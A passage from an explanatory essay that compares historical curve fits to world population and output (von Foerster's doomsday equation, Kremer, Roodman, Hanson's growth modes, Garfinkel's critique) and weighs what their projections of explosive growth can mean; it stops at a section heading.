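One objection is that institutions mattered more than population. In Jones's (1999) simulation of the world economy from 25,000 BCE to the twentieth century, the number of new ideas per year rose by a factor of about 110,000. Population growth accounted for a factor of 108, and earlier ideas making later ones easier to find accounted for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 came from an increase in the share of output that went to inventors, which Jones interprets as better property rights. That increase contributed about eight of the seventeen doublings in new ideas per year, and population growth about seven. Without the twentieth-century improvement in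 property rights, the simulated Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

The factor of 245 comes from changes in property rights that Jones introduced to make the simulation match the population record, not from measurements of actual institutions. Those changes may therefore also stand in for other things the model leaves out. Kremer answers the objection by arguing that institutions can dominate over short periods or in comparisons between countries, while population still dominates in the long run. That holds only if the quality of institutions is independent of population. If larger societies also developed better institutions, the theory could attribute the effects of those institutions to population.

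Disease and war cause a different problem, because they change population without any change in technology. Kremer notes that the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and that China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the century of the Mongol conquests. In Jones's model, a shock like the Black Death raises survivors' wages and slows technical progress. Income and population can therefore move in opposite directions for some time even if the theory is correct, so the theory is hard to test over short periods. If disease kept population well below what the land could feed, population would also be a poor measure of technology.

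The simple models also assume that people never lose knowledge. Archaeological evidence shows that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. On nearby Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after rising seas isolated it. Kremer acknowledged that in a model with such losses, a small population could stagnate or die out, much as in Roodman's poverty trap, but he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

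Population is also a crude measure of the number of inventors. Kremer and Lee counted everyone, which is more plausible for periods when most improvements came from people tinkering at their ordinary work. In modern economies, a small and changing share of people do research. Jones (2022) adds that many talented people, including women and people in China and India, never got the chance to do it. The number of active inventors can therefore grow much faster or slower than population.

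Even if population growth had been exactly proportional to population, that would not prove that more people caused faster progress. Kremer shows that the same pattern would appear if population had no effect (λ = 0) and each advance in technology made the next one much easier (β = −3). He rejects this alternative because, if it were true, the rough doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made its growth rate eight times higher. That is a strong argument about the modern period, but he concedes that the parameters could have been different earlier. He also acknowledges that a series of unrelated historical events might explain the record, but prefers the feedback loop because it is simpler and follows from the nonrivalry of ideas. Those are good reasons to take the theory seriously, but they can't establish whether larger populations caused the inventions behind farming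 and industry.

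## Fitting one accelerating curve to the whole record

Growth theory allows the scale effect B to take a wide range of values, so researchers have tried to estimate it from historical data. They fit a single curve, growth rate = s × level^B, to the whole record of population or GWP and extend the curve into the future. The main attempts date from 1960, 1993 and 2020.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins by contrasting people with other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding and competition for food stop them. People can communicate and work together against hazards, so a larger human population might grow faster instead of slower.

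To test this idea, the three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, a method that finds the curve with the smallest squared distances from the data. The result was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Since the exponent is almost 1, population on this curve is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Population doubles each time the remaining years halve. The exponent corresponds to a B of 1/0.99, or 1.01, in the general equation. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%.

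Roodman is unsure how the researchers did this calculation in the age of the slide rule. He suspects they first chose the end date somewhat informally, which would have left only a straight line to fit.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought the date was fairly secure. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, close to Deevey's estimate of 125,000, but puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

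### How the forecast turned out

The table compares the curve's value at the start of each year with the population figures in Roodman's series, which ends in 2019. The actual figure for 2020 is the 2019 figure plus one more year of growth at the latest rate.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 8% too low |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 11% too low |
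| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.7 | 3.5 times too high |

The curve gives a world population of 205 billion at the start of 2026. The actual population that year was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the equation's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993 (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). That is true of the population totals, but the actual growth rate fell below the curve's about a decade earlier. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, faster than the curve's 1.6%, and the two rates were about equal in the 1970s. In the 1980s the curve required 2.4% a year, but actual growth slowed to 1.7%. The totals stayed close for another decade because the curve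 had started below the real population and, though now growing faster, did not overtake it until about 1993.

The equation for any accelerating curve specifies how growth depends on size. The curve can match a population's size for years after growth has stopped following that equation.

Later refits also find a break in the second half of the twentieth century. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, examined 1 divided by the growth rate, which on a hyperbolic curve falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. In their data this pattern holds for about 290 years of the industrial era and then reverses for the last six decades. However, their 206 data points come from smoothing scattered estimates, which can make early growth look more regular than it was. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population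 crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe all 12,000 years with a different equation, but only by letting its main parameter change over time. Around 1970 that parameter switches from positive to negative, which means that having more people began to slow growth instead of speeding it up.

### What people said when the date passed

MacEachern (2026) reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the 1960 paper caused a sensation when it came out, and that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed it. The paper drew attention again in autumn 2026.

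The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years on either side, and its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years.

Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never expected the singularity to happen. According to Rocha, he wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a complex system will keep following its past pattern, and to persuade people to act on population growth before limited resources stopped it.

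The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady. In 1960 this would have meant halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. No such mechanism was set up worldwide, but the birth rate fell by about half anyway, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. In Cohen's view, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

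The main uncertainty was whether the equation would keep holding, and the margin of five and a half years didn't cover that. A margin of error from a curve fit assumes that the equation will keep holding and describes only how precisely the data determine the curve.

### Kremer's regressions

Von Foerster's group fitted population as a function of time, so a plague that set population back by a century would put every later observation off the curve. In 1993, Kremer instead fitted growth as a function of population. For each interval in his million-year series, he tested how well the population at the start predicted the average annual growth rate. Because each prediction started from the actual population, an earlier setback would not throw off the later ones.

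Using data ending in 1960, just before population growth began to slow, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate if the model is correct.) Another version gave 1.03. With these values, a doubled population would grow 2.0 to 2.3 times as fast.

Both estimates are near the 1960 estimate of 1.01, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because most estimates of ancient population go back to the same few authors. Several other researchers refitted the 1960 curve between 1996 and 2016. Roodman notes that they didn't describe their methods precisely and apparently gave no standard errors.

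### Why shocks have to affect later growth

Roodman mainly criticizes Kremer's treatment of chance. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a war or a lucky invention changes that size and therefore all later growth.

Suppose B is 1 and an economy of size 100 is growing at 1% a year. Without any shocks, it reaches 500 after 80 years. If good luck at the start raises its size to 110, its growth rate also rises, to 1.1%, and it reaches 917 after 80 years. If bad luck instead cuts its size to 90, it reaches only 321. The two shocks are the same size, but the lucky economy ends up 417 above the economy without shocks, while the unlucky one ends up only 179 below it. Over a long period, chance can therefore produce a few extremely large outcomes.

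Kremer's regression adds one shock to the average growth of each interval, without modeling how a shock would affect later growth within that interval. His intervals range from years to hundreds of thousands of years, and in the longest ones an early shock could have altered most of the growth that followed, so his method probably makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they are.

Roodman wrote his alternative in June 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. In his model, three things change GWP at every instant:

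- **Reinvestment** raises GWP, and its effect on the growth rate increases with GWP according to the scale effect B.
- **Wear** lowers GWP at a constant percentage rate, or raises it if the estimated rate turns out to be positive.
- **Random shocks** push GWP up or down, and each one carries over into later growth.

This equation, a close relative of one economists use to model interest rates, gives the probability of every possible level of GWP at any later date, given a starting level. Roodman then looked for the parameters that made the observed GWP figures most probable, each given the one before it.

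Roodman tested the method on simulated histories in which the true value of B was 0.55. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. The simulated data came from Roodman's own model, so his method was bound to do better, but the test shows how much more precise it can be when the model is right.

Roodman tied the size of the model's shocks to its other two terms more because this gives the equation an exact solution than because of historical evidence. He acknowledges that the choice may lead him to misjudge how random economic history has been.

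### Roodman's estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his GWP series. Two start in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. After 1950, he used either every year or one observation per decade plus 2019. The median explosion year is the year by which GWP has a 50% chance of reaching infinity, starting from its 2019 level.

| Data start | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
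|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1 million BCE | every decade | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | every decade | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. Language probably emerged 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and may have changed how technology develops, so the same parameters might not apply before and after it. Annual data also include short-lived booms and recessions, which he thinks lower the estimate of B.

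All four versions reject constant exponential growth. With a B of 0.55, an economy twice as large grows about 1.5 times as fast. This is a much weaker response than Kremer found, but it still leads to a singularity. The choice of data moves the median date by 32 years, so it matters more than the standard errors suggest.

In the fits that start in 1 million BCE, one equation with fixed parameters also has trouble producing both a million years of near-stagnation and a few thousand years of rapid growth. The version with annual data gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off from its starting point. Roodman ran 99 simulated histories with it, and growth took off within a quarter of a million years in only one. Humanity may just have been very lucky, but Roodman also considers the simpler explanation that the model is substantially incomplete, and says that it surely is.

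Fits that start in 10,000 BCE do better. In the preferred version, most of the observed GWP figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But the simulations vary widely in when growth explodes. When they start from GWP in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes in 1527 CE, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

Under Roodman's assumptions about the other inputs, the estimated B of 0.55 implies that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, has averaged about zero since 10,000 BCE. He estimates β at about 3 from US data since 1930. Either ideas have become harder to find only recently, or some of the growth attributed to easy discovery in a single-input model had other causes.

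### Checks for errors in the data

Ancient GWP figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so Roodman repeated the preferred fit with altered data. He first lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, which cut the oldest by 63% and the newest by 1%. B fell to 0.49 and the median explosion date moved to 2050. He then raised the figures in the same way, which made the oldest 2.7 times as large. B rose to 0.62 and the date moved to 2043.

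These checks show that the result doesn't depend on the overall level of the ancient figures. But they don't test for errors in the shape of the series, because they move neighbouring figures up or down together. If McEvedy and Jones chose some of their estimates to fit a smoothly accelerating curve, the altered series would still contain that curve.

Roodman also tried De Long's GWP estimates, which stop in 2000. For a fair comparison, he cut his own series off at the same date. B was then 0.60 with his series and 0.52 with De Long's, and the median explosion year was 2031 with his and 2022 with De Long's.

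The 2022 date has now passed, but that alone doesn't refute the model, which implied a 50% chance of a later explosion. It is a more serious problem that the predicted date moves later as newer data are added. Roodman's own series pointed to 2031 with data up to 2000, and to 2047, sixteen years later, with data up to 2019.

### Results for population and income

Roodman applied the same model to other series that start in 10,000 BCE. For population alone, B is 0.56, almost the same as for GWP, but the median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The date is later because the fit includes the recent slowdown in population growth. This B is about half of Kremer's 1.03, but the two estimates differ in method and in the years they cover.

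The model fits income per person poorly. B is estimated at 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which Roodman used to represent the most productive economies. Both fitted models have a median explosion date before 6600 BCE when started from their 10,000 BCE levels. Income per person stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose very quickly, which is hard to reproduce without population as a separate variable. Roodman had expected trouble because the model assumes that a quantity is reinvested in itself, which makes little sense for a ratio of output to people.

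### Where the curve misses

Roodman calculated the percentile at which each new GWP figure fell in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the model were right, each figure would be a random draw from that distribution. The percentiles would then be evenly spread, and a high one would not make the next any more likely to be high or low.

Both fits with annual data fail both tests. The fits with one observation per decade pass the test for even spread, though Roodman warns that this may be only because they have too few observations to reveal a problem. They still fail the second test, since high percentiles tend to follow high ones and low percentiles low ones.

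The model's predictions miss in two recent periods. The percentiles climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, when growth was faster than predicted. From 1960 onwards, the percentiles fall with every observation because growth did not accelerate as much as predicted.

Those percentiles come from a fit that already includes the Industrial Revolution, so Roodman also predicted each observation from earlier data only, and the pattern became stronger. A forecaster using the model in 1820 would have underestimated growth over the next century, and one using it in 1960 would have overestimated growth since then.

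Such long runs of errors in the same direction are a problem for a model that treats deviations as independent shocks. They suggest that something lasting changed around 1820 and again around 1960. The model leaves out at least one major change, the fall in fertility. Garfinkel separately asks whether the earlier data support a single curve.

### From a 19-year doubling to infinity

A short calculation shows how a projection reaches infinity so soon. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, each doubling takes 2^−0.55, or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. The doublings after 2019 would therefore take:

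13.0 + 8.9 + 6.1 + 4.1 + … = 41 years.

On this path, the economy becomes infinite in about 2060. By 2054 it has doubled five times and is 32 times its 2019 size.

Roodman's preferred fit gives 2047 because it starts from a growth rate faster than the actual one. Its parameters imply that an economy as large as the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7% a year, but actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The model attributes the shortfall to chance and assumes that growth will immediately return to the faster rate.

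At the growth rate of 3.1% a year expected for 2026, the time left is 1 / (0.55 × 0.031), or about 59 years, which puts the singularity around 2085. The same B can therefore give 2047, 2060 or 2085, depending on how much of the recent slowdown one treats as temporary.

People can also check the 2060 path soon, because the first of its shorter doublings would have to finish by 2032. That would require average growth of about 5.5% a year from 2019.

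### What an infinite projection can mean

Roodman identifies three things that the equation ignores and that matter more as growth speeds up.

The first is the time innovations take to spread. Ignoring it may be reasonable when the economy grows by 1% a year, but probably not if it grew by 1% an hour. With this delay included, output no longer becomes infinite but could still become enormous, and Roodman thinks advanced AI is the most plausible way for that to happen.

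The second is choice. In the model, society reinvests output according to fixed rules, however fast the economy is growing. Real people would notice growth speeding up and might even foresee it. Someone who expected to be ten times richer in a few years might save less today, for example, which would slow growth. Fixed rules cause little error in a model of a steady economy, but they become less realistic the further an economy moves from anything people have experienced.

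The third is nature. Production uses up resources, and the energy available on Earth comes from the sun and the planet's interior at a limited rate. Adding a fixed stock of natural resources to Roodman's larger, multi-input growth model slows growth but doesn't prevent the explosion. He therefore ran a version in which resources slowly renew and economic activity depletes them. The renewal brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years, but resources collapse as output takes off, and output falls to zero soon afterwards.

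Roodman uses this simulation to show that a model with accelerating growth need not produce an infinity, so the infinity in the simpler version is no reason to reject all such models. He doesn't offer it as a forecast, partly because people would probably react before resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow much faster or collapse. The simulation supports both possibilities but doesn't estimate the probability of either.

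## Fitting separate growth modes and projecting the next one

In a paper he revised several times in 2000, Hanson fitted separate growth modes to the long record instead of a single curve. He used 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE, most of them De Long's, and expressed output as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income.

### A sum of four exponentials

The simplest version sums several exponential terms, each with its own starting size and growth rate. A large, slow-growing term dominates at first, until a fast-growing term that started tiny overtakes it.

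| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | about 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | more than 6.3 |

Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting relative to the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an earlier mode. He reports an average error of 1.8% for his fit of separate growth modes, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola.

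Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too quickly from one term to the next. To go from a tenth of output to nine tenths, a new term has to grow 81-fold relative to the old one, which takes just over six doublings. At 15 years per doubling, industry would have taken over from farming in about a century. The actual acceleration took longer, so the fit is visibly much worse without the 58-year mode in between.

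### Three modes with adjustable transitions

Hanson's preferred version drops the unnamed mode and changes how the others combine. If x is the old mode and y the new one, then:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. When a = 1, it is a plain sum. When a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is instant. The closer a gets to 0, the longer the switch takes.

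The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. Suppose the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one. In a plain sum (a = 1), its weight is 9%. With a = 2.4 its weight is only 0.4%, so the new mode hardly affects growth until it has nearly caught up, and then it takes over fast. With a = 0.094 its weight is 45%.

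Those two exponents are the ones Hanson estimated for farming and industry:

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

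This version has eight free parameters, the same number as the four-exponential fit, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller.

Hanson argues that the transition to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so one way of living replaced the other. Industry and farming instead helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

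Hanson acknowledges that the dates make it hard to take these labels literally. If industry became the larger part only in 2020, much of the modern non-farming economy must belong to the "old" mode. The modes also cannot be two sectors whose outputs add up, because with an exponent of 0.094, total output is about 1,600 times the size of either mode when the two are equal.

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also far shorter than any the world economy has had. When the programmer Hal Finney questioned it on a mailing list, Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, replied that the growth rate midway through a transition is only half the final rate. The observed 15-year doubling was therefore consistent with the model. On this account, world growth was still rising toward nearly 12% a year.

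*Phase transitions and AGI*, a forum post that reuses Hanson's modes, offers a different reason for the late date. Industry reached different countries at different times, so a model of the world total has to treat these staggered starts as one slow transition. A commenter objected that Britain, where industry began, was growing at less than 1% a year at the start.

### How fast the next mode would be

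To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. He divides the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each past speed-up and gets new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would be about seven million times larger after a year.

Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise", but the precision depends on the 6.3-year doubling time. The next table repeats the calculation with doubling times the world economy has actually had.

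| Industrial doubling time | Speed-up as from brains to hunting | As from hunting to farming | As from farming to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (three-mode fit) | 2.1 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (De Long's adjusted series, 1950–2000) | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 19 years (GWP, 2000–2019) | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 21 weeks |

The last column changes most because its calculation uses the industrial doubling time twice. Slower industrial growth gives the next mode a lower starting point and reduces the speed-up from farming to industry, from about 145 times to 61 or 48.

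The four-exponential fit gives a much wider range. Applying its four speed-ups to a 15-year doubling time produces new doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The shortest is under three weeks, and the longest corresponds to growth of about 19% a year.

Hanson's published forecasts moved between these ranges. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a doubling time of one month to four years. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. The October 2000 revision barely changed the speed but weakened the wording. The later text, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see" and "roughly two weeks or less", and Hanson's revised abstract says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

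In 2008, IEEE Spectrum published Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every week to month in the next growth mode. He derived this from a 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. Starting from a doubling time of about six years would give a range closer to the published one.

### When it would arrive

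To estimate when the next mode will begin, Hanson assumes that modes end after similar amounts of growth. He counts a mode's doublings by comparing output at the end of its period with what output would have been without it. By that count, industry had produced more doublings by 2000 than hunting or farming ever did, even though the three-mode fit has industry becoming dominant only in 2020. He therefore also tried counting only the doublings that occur while a mode dominates.

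| Method | Dates from past economic modes | Date from animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Four-exponential fit, all doublings | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Three-mode fit, all doublings | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Three-mode fit, doublings while dominant | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these ten dates had already passed without a new mode when Hanson published them, and the next is 2032, so the years since 2000 have not tested the dates. The forecast would be hard to refute anyway, because its dates span two centuries.

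The later dates also assume fast growth until then. In 2008, Hanson counted ten industrial doublings so far and put the sixteenth, which would match the number of doublings in the growth of animal brains, at around 2075. That requires a doubling about every 11 years. If each doubling took 19 years, the remaining six would last until about 2120.

*Phase transitions and AGI* uses the same mode lengths to estimate probabilities. It assumes that a mode's chance of ending is the same in every doubling, but that nobody knows what this chance is. The evidence consists of two completed modes, of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and a current one that has lasted 10. These add up to 26.4, and the chance that the current mode survives another m doublings is then:

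(26.4 / (26.4 + m))²

The chance that the current growth mode ends within two doublings is about 14%. The median time remaining is about eleven doublings, or two centuries at the recent pace. The post also gives a simpler estimate, a fixed 10% chance per doubling, which puts the median at about seven doublings. Both calculations treat the two completed modes as random draws from one distribution, which is their most doubtful assumption.

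### How long transitions take

Hanson observed that each transition took less time than the previous mode's doubling time. His own fit is consistent with this when a transition is measured as the time in which the new mode's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90%. By that measure, the transition to farming took about 2,400 years, or 1% of a hunting doubling time. The transition to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 47% of a farming doubling time.

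So the observation holds in both cases, but the two fractions differ by a factor of more than 40. It gives an upper limit based on two examples, and is a poor guide to how long another transition would take. The difference also fits poorly with Hanson's later statement on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that transitions are similarly sudden.

AI Impacts looked for abrupt changes by searching the record of gross world product for doublings at least four times as fast as any completed before them. It found two apparent examples. One falls between 4000 and 3000 BCE, which fits a sharp transition to farming, though the population figures for those dates are mostly guesses.

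Even a gradual transition would look sudden to people living through it, because the new mode grows so fast. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, reposted by Finney (2004), gives an example. Suppose the world economy is growing at 6% a year in 2040 and the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one. The change in 2041 would be no larger than an ordinary yearly fluctuation, but growth might then reach 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

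Finney asked how this fitted with another of Hanson's essays, in which he concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies such as the computer. In that essay, Hanson thought a single new technology was unlikely to produce very high growth quickly.

### The model against the record

Hanson tested both versions by refitting them using only data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with the actual 37-fold rise in output. The four-exponential version forecast a 35-fold rise, while the three-mode version forecast only 22-fold because it put the industrial transition at about 2060. But the three-mode version's estimate of the final doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, and Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

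The four-exponential result is impressive for a forecast a century ahead. But Hanson chose the model after seeing the twentieth century, and part of the 37-fold rise comes from De Long's rough adjustment for new goods.

Growth since 2000 is a fairer test because Hanson could not have known it. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019 in Roodman's data, and allowing for new goods at De Long's rate would raise that to about 2.3-fold. The four-exponential fit comes close, implying 2.4-fold growth over those years, while the three-mode fit, which Hanson preferred, implies 2.7-fold. For 2026, the three-mode fit implies growth of nearly 6%, about twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast.

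This gap will keep widening unless growth speeds up. In both versions the growth rate can only rise, because faster terms always gain on slower ones, so a lasting slowdown can appear only as error. A passage quoted in the comments on *Hyperbolic growth* describes the recent record as "a stable decrease of almost 50 percent" in the growth rate over four doublings. If that slowdown lasts, growth will never reach the 6.3-year doubling time on which the forecast of one to two weeks is based.

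### How regular the pattern is

The case for the forecast is that three speed-ups were within a factor of two of one another. This similarity depends heavily on the choice of formula. The three-mode and four-exponential fits match the same 54 data points about equally well, but the speed-ups in the four-exponential fit range from 4 to 270 times. The speed-up for industry in the three-mode fit also depends on a growth rate that the world has not reached.

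Hanson took the only non-economic speed-up of the three from fossil evidence that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, while brain volume relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years, a rate he compared with the growth of human output. The largest brain is a maximum and world output is a total, so it isn't clear that their growth rates belong in one series. Hanson conceded that the two are not directly comparable, and in April 2000 he stated the hundredfold pattern conditionally, "if we count" animal brains as an earlier mode. By 2004 he had extended the series to the expansion of the universe, whose doubling time of ten billion years is about 300 times that of animal brains.

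The projection also depends on when the hunting era began. *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that it may date back only to about 200,000 BCE. If the same growth took a tenth of the time, hunting output doubled about every 22,000 years. Growth would then have sped up about 1,500 times from brains to hunting but only 25 times from hunting to farming, so the two ratios would no longer be close. Dividing a 6.3-year doubling time by these ratios gives next doubling times of a day and a half and 13 weeks, respectively.

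Readers of Overcoming Bias raised the problem of hindsight. One hoped Hanson would in future declare his tests before seeing the data, and another wondered whether the output estimates had been made independently of the exponential curves he fitted to them. Hanson's list leaves out language, writing, cities and electricity because they didn't visibly change the growth rate. This rule is consistent, but it selects for large jumps, so the modes on the list are bound to be much faster than the ones before them.

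Roodman objects that Hanson gives no theoretical motivation for the model, which leaves it unclear why growth modes should be regular. Taken literally, the model implies that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago, at levels too small to notice. With a 6.3-year doubling time, industry would have doubled more than 300,000 times before 2020.

Hanson's verbal account is more plausible. A new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. He suggests science as a possible example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Thresholds would explain why each new mode didn't start sooner, but they don't let us predict where the next threshold lies or how much faster growth would be beyond it.

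## Whether the data can tell the two models apart

Roodman and Hanson fitted very different models to much the same data. The models differ most clearly on the farming era. Roodman's single curve implies that growth kept speeding up throughout the era, while Hanson's model treats it as a single mode with a roughly constant growth rate.

### Garfinkel's search for early acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel looked for this early acceleration and found almost no sign of it. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The alternative he considered was that growth sped up in a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

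Garfinkel's first objection is to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

He then took the figures at face value and estimated B from population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one data point at a time. The estimate was not clearly above 0 until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

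This interval rules out Kremer's value of about 1, but it includes values with very different implications. World population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 438 million in 1500. That increase would have made growth about ten times as fast if B were 0.5, left it unchanged if B were 0, and cut it by more than half if B were −0.2. So Garfinkel failed to detect acceleration, which is weaker than finding evidence that there was none.

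The result also depends on how much weight each growth rate gets, since some cover much longer periods than others. When Garfinkel weighted them by length, B was clearly above 0 for most of the record, but mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which roughly covers the first shift to farming. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from 0 until around the Industrial Revolution.

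The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of the post but accepted that the early data are too poor to settle the question. He pointed out in the comments that a 50% error in the population for 1 CE would change the answer. With 168 million people in that year, population grew 1.7 times as fast over the next 1,500 years as over the previous 10,000. With 252 million, close to Biraben's estimate, growth slowed slightly.

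### A two-mode series that looks hyperbolic

Fits to the whole record find a B well above 0, but Garfinkel argues that we can learn little from this. If an economy didn't grow before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, the same regression would give a B above 0. The regression mainly detects that growth is faster now than it used to be.

A made-up example shows how easily a hyperbola can fit data produced by exponential growth modes. Suppose an economy is the sum of two such modes. The farming mode starts at 1 and doubles every 2,000 years for 10,000 years, reaching 32. The industrial mode doubles every 50 years and reaches 512 at the end. The table compares the total at twelve unevenly spaced dates with the hyperbola with a B of 1 that best fits the logarithms of the data.

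| Years before the end | Two-mode series | Hyperbola | Error of the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 98% too high |
| 5,000 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 30% too low |
| 3,000 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 42% too low |
| 2,000 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 39% too low |
| 1,000 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 15% too low |
| 500 | 27.4 | 37.1 | 35% too high |
| 300 | 36.8 | 59.1 | 60% too high |
| 200 | 61.9 | 84.0 | 36% too high |
| 150 | 94.4 | 106.5 | 13% too high |
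| 100 | 159 | 145 | 9% too low |
| 50 | 287 | 229 | 20% too low |
| 0 | 544 | 538 | 1% too low |

The series grows 544-fold, and the hyperbola stays within a factor of two of it throughout and accounts for 95% of the variation in its logarithms. Letting the exponent vary barely improves the fit and gives a B of about 1.05, even though B is 0 within each mode. Most of the hyperbola's errors would be hard to notice in real data, since published estimates of ancient world population can differ by more than a factor of two.

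The fitted hyperbola reaches infinity 37 years after the series ends. Over those 37 years, the two-mode economy grows by only 63%.

High scores on ordinary measures of fit therefore don't identify the right model. For example, *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted two hyperbolas to world population between 1 and 1973 CE, one equivalent to a B of 1 and the other to a B of 0.5. These values have very different implications for growth, yet the curves accounted for 99.9% and 99.6% of the variation, respectively.

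Someone who expects to find revolutions could also mistakenly see them in data from continuous acceleration. Christiano simulated economies with continuous, random acceleration and found that two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted the simulated data well.

### What counts as a bad fit

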